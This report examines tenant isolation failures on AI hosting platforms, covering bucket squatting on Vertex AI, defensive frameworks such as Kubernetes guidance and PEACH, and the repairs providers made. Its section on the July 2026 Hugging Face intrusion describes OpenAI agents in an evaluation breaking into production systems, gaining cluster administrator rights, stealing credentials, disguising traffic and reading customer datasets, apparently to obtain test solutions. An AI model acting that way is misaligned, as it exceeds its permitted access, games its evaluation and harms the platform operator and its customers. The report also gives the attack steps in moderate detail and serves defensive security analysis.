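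A month later, a developer at the clinic uploads the letter summariser without specifying a bucket. The kit generates the default name, detects that the bucket exists and copies the model into it. The attacker now has the clinic's model and could end the attack there.

To run code as well, the attacker has to replace the file before Vertex AI reads it. In Unit 42's test, the attacker's program detected the upload after 0.8 seconds and had swapped the model after 1.4 seconds. Vertex AI read the file about 2.5 seconds after the upload, which was about a second after the swap. The attacker needs an automated program because a person could not react and swap the file within 2.5 seconds.

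The clinic's developer sees a normal upload and deploys the model. When the serving container loads the model's pickle file, the attacker's code runs and can collect temporary credentials from the metadata service and send them to the attacker.

In the test, those credentials belonged to an identity in the Google-owned tenant project. They let Hadad read models from other deployments in that project, including the full trained weights of one model. They also revealed the names of the victim's BigQuery tables and who had access to the datasets, though Hadad doesn't report reading the tables' contents. Unit 42 had gained similar access to other deployments' models in 2024, so Google's fix for that finding evidently didn't block every way of reaching them.

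The attack did not work in regions where a project already had its default bucket, or against developers who always specified a bucket. Nobody has published an estimate of how many projects were vulnerable. Unit 42 saw no real attacks, according to The Hacker News.

### Crossing between tenants without a shared machine

Unlike Unit 42's earlier Vertex AI studies, this one showed a way to reach another customer's resources. An attacker with no permissions in the victim's project could copy the victim's model and run code in its deployment.

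The victim's own software sent the model to the attacker, and the victim's own deployment started the hostile code, so the attacker didn't need to run anything on a machine shared with the victim. Separate virtual machines, or even separate hardware for each customer, would have made no difference because the two customers shared only a list of storage names.

Google's storage permissions worked correctly, unlike those of Hugging Face's image registry. The attacker changed a file in a bucket the attacker owned, and the mistake was sending the victim's model to that bucket.

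### Why a random name and an ownership check solve different problems

Unit 42 reported the upload flaw on 5 March 2026, and Google rated it at the highest severity within five days. Google fixed it in two stages. Version 1.144.0, released on 31 March, added a random value to the end of the default bucket name. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, made the kit check who owns the bucket before uploading a model.

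A long random value in a bucket's name stops an attacker from creating the bucket first, because there are too many possible names to claim. This works only while the name stays unknown. CloudFormation's random string was the same in every region, so a customer who revealed one bucket name in public code also revealed the names of buckets that didn't exist yet in other regions.

Random names don't help with deleted buckets either. When a customer deletes an ordinary S3 bucket, its name becomes available to everyone. An old script that still uses the name may then send files to whoever creates a new bucket with that name.

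An ownership check protects the customer in both situations, however the attacker learned the name. But it can't recover the name, so a service that requires a predictable name can only stop if somebody else has taken it. Amazon's first CloudFormation fix left customers exposed to this kind of disruption, which is why the full repair took until June.

| Problem | Random name | Ownership check |
|---|---|---|
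| Attacker guesses the name and creates the bucket first | Makes guessing impractical | Stops the service from using the bucket |
| Attacker learns the name from public code | No protection | Stops the service from using the bucket |
| Somebody re-creates a deleted bucket | No protection if old settings still contain the name | Stops the service from using the bucket |
| Attacker takes the name just to block the service | Makes guessing impractical | No protection |

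Ownership checks are also easy to leave out. The default identity that Amazon created for EMR had a rule that allowed access only to buckets in the customer's own account. With that rule, squatting made the set-up fail but exposed no files. However, the permissions that Amazon suggested to customers who created the identity themselves didn't include the rule. A customer who saw the error and followed those suggestions would have made the set-up work by giving the attacker access. Some customers also can't apply the rule everywhere, because they have good reasons to use another account's bucket.

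Customers get Google's ownership check only if they install version 1.148.0 or later. The Hacker News advises checking every place where the kit runs, including notebooks and automated training pipelines. Choosing a bucket explicitly, as Hadad recommends, avoids the default name. Customers could easily have missed the problem because the flaw had no CVE number when Unit 42 published it in June. Google Cloud's security bulletins for the platform also don't cover it, though they do cover the Experiments flaw.

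### Reserving names for their owners

In March 2026 Amazon began letting customers create buckets whose names end in their account number, the region and a short code, according to AWS's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets*. Amazon rejects any other account that tries to create a bucket with that ending, even after the customer deletes the original bucket. A service can therefore work out the name from the account number, as SageMaker used to, without the risk that another account has claimed it.

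Heise's *AWS S3* says this ends bucket squatting for new buckets, but it does so only if customers or services choose reserved names. The shared list is still the default, although a company can require its staff to use reserved names. Customers can't rename existing buckets, so to switch to a reserved name they must create a new bucket and change every program that uses the old one.

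## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems and spent about two and a half days there. They got in with a malicious dataset, and within a day they had administrator rights on several of the company's Kubernetes clusters. OpenAI later identified the agents as its own models, which were running an internal evaluation.

Hugging Face published a short notice on 16 July and a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The notice mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events, and the timeline covers 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to its summary, which appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents worked from an outside machine, and this detail came from some of their logs, which Hugging Face recovered from that machine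 while stopping the intrusion.

Those figures overstate the activity inside Hugging Face. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 3,779 of the actions date from 9 July, when the agents were still setting up their base elsewhere. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions.

### From a dataset to the worker's passwords

Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that people upload. Its worker programs run in a Kubernetes cluster and find the data by following a configuration file that the uploader wrote.

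The agents first tried server-side request forgery, like Tenable's attacks on Microsoft, by putting web addresses in this file, including the metadata service's. This failed because the worker accepted only addresses on an approved list, according to the security software company Elastic.

But the list didn't cover files on the worker. The agents switched to HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets, in which one file can point to another for its raw numbers. Their files pointed to the worker's source code and settings, and the worker returned the contents as if they were data. This let the agents read both without running any code. The settings included cloud keys and a database password.

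They then used a second flaw in the same part of the worker, which treated some configuration text as a template. Templates can contain expressions that the software evaluates, and the agents wrote one that ran their own Python code. This gave them a foothold in a production pod.

The 16 July notice had described both flaws as ways to run code, one of them through a loader for datasets that come with their own code. According to the later account, the hostile instructions were in files that the worker was supposed to treat as data, so banning dataset scripts would not have stopped either attack.

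The agents easily sent the results out through Hugging Face's own API and stored some in datasets they had created on the site. When the platform blocked direct outgoing traffic, they relayed it through an application on Spaces.

### From one worker to several clusters

Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) and noze give times for the main steps on 11 July.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did |
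|---|---|
| 10:10 | Read the worker pod's Kubernetes identity token |
| 19:53 | Gained root access to a node |
| 19:59 | Logged in to an internal database |
| 20:23 to 21:32 | Read the cluster's secrets |
| 21:23 | Joined the company's private network |
| 22:43 | Became administrators of two clusters within a second |

The approved list had protected the metadata service only from requests by the dataset loader. Once the agents could run code in the pod, they contacted the service directly and collected the node's credentials. They used these to sign in to the cluster as the node, which Wiz had also done in 2024.

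A node can request identity tokens for the pods it runs. The agents requested tokens for a storage driver, the software that connects disks to pods. Hugging Face had given this driver permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster.

The agents created a privileged pod with the node's file system available inside it, which gave them root access to the node. They escaped their container this way without exploiting any flaw in the kernel or the container software. Nanos and colleagues and Delinea both report that Hugging Face had no admission rule against such pods on this cluster. The agents went on to run their programs on eleven nodes.

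The agents could now read the cluster's secrets, one of which contained 136 keys. Hugging Face traced everything the agents did afterwards to that discovery. One key let new machines join the company's private network, which used software from Tailscale. The agents used it to enroll 181 machines during the intrusion.

Another key belonged to an internal service that connects software to the company's clusters. Hugging Face had used the same credential for many clusters and given it unlimited rights on each. The agents reached most of the clusters that accepted it.

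Delinea, which sells credential management software, points out that the agents never had to defeat a login check, because they found or created a valid credential at each step. This reading suits the company's business, but it fits the events after the initial break-in. Better credential management would have limited the damage, but it would not have fixed the two flaws in the dataset worker, which were ordinary software faults.

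### What automation changed

The agents went from root access on one node to administrator rights on two clusters in less than three hours. A skilled person could have taken the same steps, and Wiz's researchers had carried out several of them by hand. Delinea argues that automation mattered mainly because failed attempts took little effort, so the agents could try thousands of dead ends to find one route that worked.

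Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agents' actions failed. Delinea counted only 271 actions in the three phases in which the agents moved between internal systems. Elastic adds that the agents sometimes repeated steps that had already succeeded, or followed a competent attack with a malformed command. There is no human intrusion along the same route to compare this one with, so the case doesn't show how much time automation saved.

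Hugging Face's monitoring system, which used language models to sort through alerts, detected the attack and correctly linked the separate signals. But it didn't rate the result as urgent enough to call the staff on duty, which delayed the company's response over a weekend. The security team cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July.

Until then, limits that Hugging Face had set in advance did most to contain the agents. The agents could not connect to the main database behind the website, because it accepted connections only from approved addresses over a private link. The company's systems also refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys. The node's identity had no permission to change or delete cloud resources. In any case, the agents had marked their destructive requests as simulations, apparently to learn what they were allowed to do.

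The agents gained permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code, and they proposed a change as a test of the system that builds its software. Restrictions on what that system would run stopped them from going further. The company found no unauthorised changes in its code, and its published container images and packages still had the expected digests.

### Did the agents read customers' data?

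Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed a small amount of customer data. On 16 July, it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers or partners. In the 27 July timeline, it reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and some technical records of searches on its dataset server. It found no effect on other customers' models, datasets, applications or packages.

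Hugging Face first said the five datasets contained solutions to two tests of hacking ability, ExploitGym and CyberGym. According to Dubach, it revised this on 30 July to say only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to those tests. In its summary, noze answers the question about customer data with "no", which is too strong.

OpenAI's wording was also misleading. In a statement that Nanos and colleagues quote, OpenAI said its models had obtained test solutions "directly from Hugging Face's production database". Hugging Face says the agents never reached its main database. They read a different one, used for processing datasets, and the company found no sign that they had changed it or copied it in bulk.

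The agents' goal may explain why so little customer data was involved just as well as the security measures do. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted the answers to a test. An intruder looking for the clinic's patient letters would have had no reason to stop at those five datasets.

This is a serious concern because Hugging Face used one of the stolen keys to sign identity tokens, so the agents could issue valid tokens themselves. The company saw the agents use these tokens only to read private datasets that the agents had created. Tokens signed with the same key could presumably have given access to other customers' private datasets, but nobody has shown that this happened.

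The intrusion is weak evidence about the barriers between customers' running models, because the agents went through Hugging Face's internal systems, not from one customer's container into another's. As at SAP, administrator rights would have exposed any customer workloads on the clusters the agents controlled, but the intrusion doesn't show how many customers that would have affected.

These findings depend on how well Hugging Face could interpret the evidence. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and an ordinary search recovered only about a quarter of the stolen secrets. The company found the rest after working out how the traffic was disguised. It first tried commercial AI models for the analysis, but they refused much of the work because it involved real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.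 Outside specialists assisted the investigation, but the published findings are Hugging Face's own.

### How the route compares with the 2024 test

The first half of the route closely resembles the one that Wiz took through the Inference API.

| Stage | Wiz's test, 2024 | Intrusion, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer content that ran code | A model file | A dataset's configuration |
| Where the code ran | A pod for a customer's model | A pod for Hugging Face's dataset worker |
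| Credentials within reach | The node's | The node's, plus keys and passwords in the worker's settings |
| Movement inside the cluster | Acted as the node and read its own pod's secrets | Acted as the node and the storage driver, took over nodes and read the cluster's secrets |
| Other clusters | None reported | Administrator rights on several |

The 2026 intrusion proves that someone other than an invited researcher could use this kind of route against the platform, but not that Hugging Face's security had become worse since Wiz's test in 2024. Wiz's researchers had reason to stop once they had demonstrated the problem. They don't report trying to create a privileged pod, so their test doesn't show whether a rule would have blocked one at the time.

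It is harder to explain why a pod could still reach the metadata service. Wiz had described this weakness publicly, and Hugging Face said at the time that it was using Wiz's products to look for vulnerabilities and unsafe cloud settings. Hugging Face may have closed the route for customers' models but left it open for its own workers, which it had less reason to distrust. The dataset worker was the company's own program, but it handled files from strangers, so it needed the same precautions as a customer's model.

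### The repairs

Hugging Face fixed both flaws in the dataset worker, rebuilt the compromised nodes and introduced stricter admission controls. It also blocked every pod from reaching the metadata service. That block would not have protected the keys and passwords in the worker's settings, so the company gave their own identities to workloads that had still relied on stored credentials.

Hugging Face shut down the service that connected the clusters and began rebuilding it. Replacing the service's shared credential would not have been enough, because the credential gave the same unlimited rights on every cluster. Hugging Face also promised tighter checks on where credentials are used from, which could have exposed the agents when they used the node's credentials from outside the company's network. It changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

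The biggest job was probably replacing credentials. Hugging Face replaced all those used by its infrastructure, even on clusters the agents had never entered, and wiped and rebuilt one core cluster as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their own access tokens. Tailscale, whose software worked as designed, argues that the reusable network key was unnecessary because machines can prove their identity without one. Tailscale sells that alternative, but a thief can do more with a key that stays valid for months than with a credential that expires within an hour.

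## Frameworks for judging how well tenants are separated

At SAP in 2024 and at Hugging Face in 2026, the damage grew sharply once someone gained administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster. Providers therefore have to decide whether potentially hostile tenants should share a cluster. The Kubernetes project publishes guidance on that choice, and Wiz's PEACH framework offers a broader way to review a design.

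### What Kubernetes separates

The Kubernetes documentation describes tenant isolation as a spectrum from soft, for tenants who trust each other, to hard, for tenants who may be hostile. It uses a spectrum because a provider can separate tenants well in one part of a cluster and badly in another. Kubernetes offers four main tools for separating tenants.

A *namespace* provides little isolation by itself, but other rules can apply to all the pods, secrets and settings in it. Some things can't belong to a namespace, including storage classes (the types of disk a cluster offers) and extensions that add new kinds of object.

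*Access rules* determine who may read or change what in each namespace. The Kubernetes documentation calls them the most important protection for the control plane, since a tenant who can change other tenants' settings can also switch off their other defences. The agents at Hugging Face took over nodes partly because an access rule let a storage driver create pods anywhere.

*Network policies* control which pods may contact each other. The Kubernetes documentation recommends blocking all traffic between pods and then allowing only what tenants need. But the policies have no effect unless the cluster's network software supports them.

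*Admission rules* check each new pod or setting before the cluster stores it. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) reports that two common tools, Kyverno and OPA Gatekeeper, can refuse a request that breaks a rule but have no formal model of how the tenants as a whole should be separated. They catch only problems that someone has written a rule against. Kubernetes (2021) recommends a ready-made policy called Restricted as the default for tenants. It forbids running as root and removes the network capabilities that Wiz used at Replicate, but it doesn't forbid user ID 1337, so SAP could have adopted it and still been exposed.

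Even if all four tools work, tenants on the same node share its kernel, kubelet and identity, and every tenant in the cluster depends on the same control plane. An attacker who exploits the kernel doesn't have to defeat any of these tools first. An ordinary shared cluster is not a reliable boundary against tenants who run untrusted code, so Kubernetes and AWS both recommend *sandboxing*, an extra barrier between a pod and the host's kernel, for such tenants.

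### From namespaces to separate accounts

Providers can choose from several stronger arrangements, and often combine them.

| Arrangement | Attack it stops | Attack it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces with all four kinds of rule | Reading or changing another tenant's Kubernetes settings | Container escape |
| A control plane per tenant, on shared nodes | Interfering with other tenants through cluster-wide settings | Container escape |
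| gVisor sandbox | Many attacks on the host's kernel | Misuse of a shared service the pod can reach |
| Small virtual machine for each pod | Escape through a shared kernel | Misuse of a shared service, or an attack on another container in the pod |
| Dedicated nodes | Reaching neighbours directly after an escape | Using the node's identity to reach other nodes |
| Dedicated clusters | Moving through a shared control plane | Tampering with a registry or queue that several clusters use |
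| Separate cloud accounts | Using one account's identity on another tenant's resources | Bucket squatting, or theft of a provider key that works in every account |

Namespaces use almost no extra computing power. Separating network traffic can also add little overhead, even on the fast networks that AI training needs. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026) reports that small messages between containers on different nodes took about 3.11 microseconds with or without isolated virtual networks.

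A control plane per tenant costs somewhat more, because the provider must run and maintain a set of Kubernetes' central programs for each tenant. But it lets tenants install their own extensions and choose when to upgrade, which is as much a convenience as a security measure. The provider in SemiAnalysis's survey whose tenants could run code in each other's containers used this arrangement.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. Programs ask the kernel for services, such as opening a file, through *system calls*. According to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), gVisor intercepts most of these calls and handles them in a separate program for each container, so hostile code has fewer chances to exploit a flaw in the host's kernel. The extra step slows system calls. gVisor also lacks some of them, so it can't run every program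 that works in an ordinary container, as *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes. And it doesn't always make private copies of files. Two sandboxes started from the same image may use the same stored data, which can let one learn about the other by timing its own access.

Kata Containers and Firecracker run a container or pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break the software that runs the virtual machine.

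*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products built on these technologies, checking whether code could reach 14 kernel features and similar openings that past attacks had used. Code could reach 11 in an ordinary container, 5 under gVisor, 7 under Firecracker and 12 under Cloud Hypervisor, another small virtual machine. Cloud Hypervisor's higher count doesn't mean it is weaker than a container, because system calls there go to the virtual machine's own kernel rather than the host's. The study leaves out attacks by one tenant on another, so it supports only limited conclusions about hosted platforms.

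Its findings on updates apply more widely. When developers coordinated a flaw's announcement, the underlying software typically had a fix the same day, but some products built on that software were more than a year behind. A provider that buys a sandbox therefore needs to know who updates it and how quickly.

Virtual machines usually cause some loss of speed. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) found that Kata served web pages more slowly than the other systems it compared at almost every file size. In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) report that Docker started a container in 381 milliseconds, and that a container in their own company's virtual machine took 740 milliseconds longer. That delay matters for a short task, but hardly at all for a large model that takes minutes to load.

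In a test described in *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), Firecracker also had an advantage over the lighter options. Up to seven memory-intensive neighbours on the same machine slowed ordinary containers but not Firecracker's virtual machines, which had already claimed their memory from the host.

Renting a suitable machine can cost more than the loss of speed. Kata and Firecracker normally need processor features that many rented cloud machines don't offer, because those machines are already virtual. Moore and Zenla put the price of a whole physical machine from Amazon at more than $4 an hour, against less than a cent for the smallest virtual one. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since a physical machine is much larger and can hold many tenants.

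A simpler method is for the provider to reserve certain machines, called dedicated nodes, for one tenant, so an attacker who escapes a container finds only that tenant's work there. According to the Kubernetes documentation, dedicated nodes are easier to bill for than sandboxing and cause fewer compatibility problems, but they lower the risk of exposure only slightly because a skilled attacker can use the node's permissions to move through the cluster. Wiz used a node's identity this way at Hugging Face, as did the agents in 2026. The main cost of dedicated nodes is idle capacity.

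Dedicated clusters remove the shared control plane, but they require running and updating many copies of Kubernetes. The systems that connect the clusters also limit how separate they are. Hugging Face had several clusters in 2026, but one stolen credential gave the agents unlimited rights on most of them.

A separate cloud account for each tenant also limits what a stolen cloud identity can do. With separate accounts, the Health Bot token would have exposed only one tenant, unless Microsoft had given it rights in the other tenants' accounts. The drawback is mostly administrative, because the provider has to manage permissions, spending limits and monitoring in every account.

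### What GPUs add

Most sandboxes separate programs that run on a CPU and use ordinary memory. A model also needs a GPU, which has its own memory and driver, and tenants can share a GPU in several ways.

The simplest ways to share a GPU are to let programs take turns or to run them side by side under NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service*. Neither method gives each program its own hardware-protected memory or contains its faults, according to *SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud* (2026). *Multi-Instance GPU* (MIG) separates programs more strongly by dividing the chip into partitions, each with its own computing units, cache and memory, but only some recent GPUs support it, as *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) explains.

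An A100, a widely used data-centre GPU, can hold up to seven partitions. *Flex-MIG* (2025) recommends partitions for small and medium-sized models, but not for large language models that fill a GPU or need several. Tenants running the largest models need whole GPUs, so they avoid sharing a GPU with other tenants, though they may still share a node.

Tenants with separate GPU partitions still share software when their containers run on the same machine, because those containers use the same GPU driver. *PAGE404* (2026) presents an attack on GPU isolation in which the attacker and the victim each have their own container and partition, and the attacker doesn't need administrator rights. NVIDIA sells a system that gives each tenant a separate driver inside a virtual machine, but it doesn't work on ARM-based machines.

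Newer processors and GPUs can also encrypt a tenant's memory while it is in use. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes this as stronger protection for valuable models, but the encryption slows memory and makes capacity harder to share flexibly. Giving each tenant whole GPUs in its own virtual machine is easier to reason about, but a small model can leave most of an expensive chip unused.

### Where soft isolation is enough

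Hard isolation is unnecessary for many clusters. Suppose the clinic belongs to a hospital group whose departments run models on one cluster. Staff need to share data and services, and the group employs everyone who can start a job. Namespaces with sensible rules would prevent most accidents, and quotas would stop one department from using all the memory. Giving each department its own cluster would add much work for little benefit.

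AWS also describes some software services as soft multi-tenancy, because customers use the provider's application and never interact with Kubernetes directly. A service that only accepts prompts for the provider's own model could fit that description if it doesn't share nodes with customers who upload programs.

Even a well-meaning researcher at the hospital could load a poisoned public model, and its code would run with the researcher's permissions on a cluster designed for trusted users. The hospital could keep soft isolation for most of its work and run outside models in a sandbox, on nodes that hold no patient records.

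### How a PEACH review works

The Kubernetes guidance is about clusters, but many of the failures since 2024 involved queues, registries or credentials around them, which PEACH also covers. Wiz says in *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* that it developed the framework because providers had no common language for tenant isolation, no agreed minimum and no standard for how much to disclose.

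A reviewer starts with every interface that customers can use and judges how complex each one is, because a complex interface gives an attacker more control and is more likely to contain a flaw. Wiz's *Modeling Tenant Isolation* gives a data-entry form as an example of a simple interface and a program for querying databases as an example of a complex one. An interface that runs a customer's own code is among the most complex. The reviewer also notes whether all tenants share one copy of the interface or each has its own.

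Next, the reviewer identifies the boundary between those copies. Wiz lists six types: separate hardware, virtual machines, containers, divided networks, separate identities, and shared storage that protects each tenant's data with its own key. The type alone is weak evidence of how well tenants are separated, so PEACH has five factors for judging how well a provider has built the boundary.

*Privilege* requires that tenants and machines have only the permissions they need, and none over another tenant's data. *Encryption* requires a different key for each tenant's data, in storage and on the network. *Authentication* requires a unique key or certificate for communication between each tenant and the control plane, and the system must check it. *Connectivity* requires that machines can't contact each other by default and that tenants can contact only approved services. *Hygiene* requires removing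 credentials, software and logs that would help an intruder reach other tenants.

Wiz illustrated the method with ChaosDB, a flaw it found in Microsoft's Cosmos DB database service in 2021, and identified gaps in all five factors. Each customer's notebook apparently ran in a container inside a virtual machine, but Microsoft enforced the network rules inside the container, where Wiz could change them, and the virtual machine had access to a shared administrator certificate.

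Providers can improve isolation by simplifying the interface, strengthening the boundary or giving each tenant a separate copy of a shared component. Wiz's *Improving Tenant Isolation* advises that containers are usually adequate for simple interfaces but not enough on their own for complex ones, while a well-built virtual machine suits both. It also warns against "over-isolation" and suggests duplicating the most complex components first.

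### PEACH applied to the three 2024 platforms

The table applies the five factors to Wiz's published facts about Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core as they were before the fixes. All three platforms ran customers' code in containers, so each had a highly complex interface behind a boundary that Wiz considers too weak for such an interface.

| Factor | Hugging Face | Replicate | SAP AI Core |
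|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Gap: a pod could use the node's identity, and a build could overwrite shared images | Mixed: no privileged mode or Kubernetes identity, but root with two network capabilities | Gap: no root, but customers could use the proxy's user ID, and Tiller could create administrators |
| Encryption | Unknown | Gap: unencrypted traffic to the queue. Stored data unknown | Unknown |
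| Authentication | Gap: the cluster accepted the node's credentials from a customer's code. Registry login unclear | Mixed: the queue required a password, but Wiz hijacked an open connection. Separate passwords for tenants unknown | Gap: Tiller and the file shares required no login |
| Connectivity | Gap: customers' code could reach the metadata service and the registry | Gap: the model shared a network with Replicate's own software | Gap: the filter exempted user 1337 |
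| Hygiene | Gap: secrets in the pod allowed lateral movement. Their exact reach unknown | Mixed: no queue password in the pod. Node unknown | Gap: credentials in the proxy's settings, the log server and Tiller |

Counting the gaps would be misleading, partly because one mistake can appear in several rows. Hugging Face's node credentials, for example, involve privilege, authentication and connectivity.

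Replicate also does best in the table, yet it is the only one of the three where Wiz reported changing another account's request. Its precautions closed some routes but left a complete one open. Its good hygiene result may reflect only how far Wiz got, since a later escape revealed the queue's password on the node.

Wiz's researchers reported what helped their attacks and had little reason to list every protection that worked or to investigate parts they didn't need, so an unknown entry doesn't mean that a platform was safe. An engineer inside each company could have filled in the unknown entries and might have changed some of the others.

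### Would the frameworks have predicted the failures?

PEACH came out in 2022, so all three providers could have used it before Wiz tested them. An honest review would have rated each platform high risk. But almost any service that runs untrusted code in containers would get the same rating, so it would not have shown which platform was about to fail, or how.

The five factors are more useful for deciding where to look. Listing everything a model's container could contact would have led a reviewer at Replicate to the shared queue. At Hugging Face, checking what each build was allowed to overwrite would have revealed the weakness in the registry. Both checks require an accurate picture of the system but little knowledge of attacks.

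SAP is a harder case because a reviewer working from diagrams might have passed it on connectivity. The gap around user 1337 appeared only in the detailed settings of two components. Wiz recommends automatically testing whether a design works as intended, but somebody would still have had to think of a test for this gap. Authentication would have been easier to check, because a reviewer only had to ask what Tiller required of its callers.

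PEACH also fits some of the later failures well. The Health Bot token had rights over other customers' resources, which is a clear gap in privilege. The dataset worker that the agents attacked in 2026 was Hugging Face's own program, but under PEACH it would have counted as a customer-facing interface because it processed files from strangers.

Bucket squatting fits PEACH less well, because the victim's software sent a file to storage that the attacker rightfully owned. Out-of-date software, a common fault in SemiAnalysis's survey, isn't among the five factors. Wiz's *Resources* says PEACH covers only access between tenants and should be one part of a wider review.

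There is little published evidence for PEACH. Wiz applied it to ChaosDB after finding the flaw, and the table above was also made in hindsight, when gaps are much easier to see because somebody has already exploited them. A better test would have reviewers rate several platforms before attackers try to break into them. Wiz uses PEACH to review its own products, but its announcement doesn't report how many flaws those reviews have caught or missed.

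### What customers can find out

Wiz intended PEACH for customers as well as providers, and suggests that a provider could describe its isolation in a standard form without revealing sensitive details of its design. But customers can't complete a review unless the provider cooperates. Even after its researchers had broken into Microsoft's service in ChaosDB, Wiz labelled its diagram of the design "estimated".

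A customer who rents a cluster can test some things directly. Nanos and colleagues have a free tool that they say takes a few minutes to compare a cluster's software with known safe versions, but it checks only what a customer can see. A customer who only sends prompts to a model can test almost nothing. Attacking the service to learn more would normally require permission, and Together was the only neocloud Nanos and colleagues knew of that pays outsiders to report flaws.

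vCluster suggests asking a provider whether two tenants ever use the same hardware, whether it rebuilds a machine before the next tenant gets it, and whether its monitoring system separates tenants in the stored data or only in what it displays. A customer can't verify the answers, but precise answers at least commit the provider to specific claims. "We use Kubernetes namespaces" is also a useful answer, because it means containers may be the only barrier between tenants.

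### The vendors' interests

Most of the advice on tenant isolation comes from companies that sell security products. Wiz sells cloud security software, and Hugging Face became a customer around the time of the 2024 research. However, using Wiz's PEACH framework doesn't require its products. People from Google, Netflix, IBM and Cisco commented on the framework before publication, and AWS reviewed the accompanying white paper. This makes PEACH more credible as a list of sensible precautions, but it doesn't show that the framework can predict failures.

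Other vendors tend to recommend the layer they sell. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which makes virtual machines for containers, and their comparison favours Edera's product on several measures. Hedgehog sells network software, and its *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't* argues that neither containers nor virtual machines can separate tenants on GPU clusters and that the network is the best remaining boundary.

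Hedgehog argues against virtual machines on the grounds that operators have to switch off a hardware memory protection to get full GPU performance. Switching it off weakens isolation, but that isn't a reason to dismiss every virtual machine. Nanos and colleagues, whose survey Hedgehog cites as support, found that platforms that put every container in a virtual machine were much more secure than those that relied on containers alone.

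Hedgehog also estimates that dividing the network properly would cut the share of a cluster affected by a typical incident from about 72% to 4%, and be worth $7 million a year on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. These figures come from the company's own model, not from recorded incidents. Dividing the network is reasonable advice because it limits where an intruder can go, but it would not have protected Replicate, where the customer's model and the provider's software shared a network inside a single pod.

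## How providers changed tenant separation after 2024

A provider can repair a cross-tenant break by closing the route the researchers used, or by changing the design so that the next mistake exposes less. Most of the repairs publicly described since 2024 closed routes. Closing a route can take a few hours, while a redesign may require moving programs to other machines and splitting up shared credentials. Outsiders rarely see a redesign happen.

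### Replicate fixed the connection and kept the queue

Replicate was the fastest, adding encryption and tightening network privileges within a day, according to the summary of Nick Stenning's post. Wiz wrote that it had "rarely encountered such professionalism" from a company it reported flaws to.

Both repairs were mostly changes to settings, which helps explain why they were quick. They were also broader than necessary, since Replicate encrypted all its internal traffic and not just the connection Wiz had hijacked. But many customers' requests still went through a central Redis queue, and a single password gave access to all of it. Wiz's researchers discovered this when they returned, used the NVIDIA container escape, and read the password on the node.

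According to the same slides, Wiz worked with the security teams of Replicate and DigitalOcean on fixes, but the slides give no details. Both companies at least had to update NVIDIA's toolkit more than once, because the first fix was incomplete and NVIDIAScape then required another. If a provider did nothing else, each newly discovered flaw in the toolkit would have left its customers exposed again.

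Ben-Sasson recommends a second barrier, such as virtual machines or gVisor, but doesn't say whether either company added one. At DigitalOcean, the powerful Kubernetes credentials on the node were as much of a problem as the container escape. An updated toolkit keeps customers away from those credentials only until someone finds another way out of a container. Wiz doesn't say whether DigitalOcean changed its design to give each node narrower credentials.

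### SAP's first repair lasted twelve days

SAP received Wiz's report on 25 January 2024 and opened a case two days later. On 16 February it fixed what Wiz calls the "first vulnerability" and replaced the relevant secrets. On 28 February Wiz got around the fix using two new flaws. By 15 May SAP had deployed fixes for everything Wiz had reported.

Wiz doesn't explain what the February fix changed. SAP may well have started with the network filter's exemption for user 1337, since Wiz lists that bug first. If SAP repaired only the filter, the two new flaws Wiz found may have provided another way past it.

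SAP could replace only its own keys. If an attacker had copied customers' keys, the customers would have had to revoke them. Wiz doesn't mention any customers having to do this, which is consistent with its statement that no customer data was compromised.

It is hard to tell from Wiz's timeline whether SAP's May fixes changed the design. Wiz had reported the log server, the file shares and Tiller (the cluster's installer) as separate bugs. SAP may have made each service check who was calling, which would be a real improvement in the design because customers' code could no longer use a service just by reaching it over the network. Or SAP may have put stricter network rules in front of the same open services, which would fix every reported bug but leave only one barrier between a training job and Tiller.

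### Hugging Face and the Spaces secrets

In its April 2024 statement, Hugging Face said it had "significantly" segmented the areas where models run and made them more secure. This sounds like a design change, but the statement doesn't explain what the company separated from what. Customers' models might have moved to their own clusters or nodes, or stayed where they were behind new network rules. The statement covers the shared image registry only through a general assurance that the company had resolved every issue related to the exploit.

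Hugging Face had also built tools that automatically corrected some of the problems Wiz's monitoring products found, mostly on Spaces. It ran several Kubernetes clusters across different regions and cloud companies, so it could easily fix a setting on one cluster and miss it on another. Monitoring helps catch those omissions, but it doesn't reduce what an intruder can reach through a weakness the scanner misses. Two years later, a pod that processed customers' datasets could still collect its node's credentials.

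On 31 May 2024, eight weeks after Wiz published its research, Hugging Face announced that somebody had gained unauthorised access to Spaces. The intruder may have obtained some of the secrets that customers store there for their applications. Kovacs reports in *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack* that the company revoked the Hugging Face tokens among those secrets, notified the affected users, hired outside investigators and informed law enforcement and data protection authorities.

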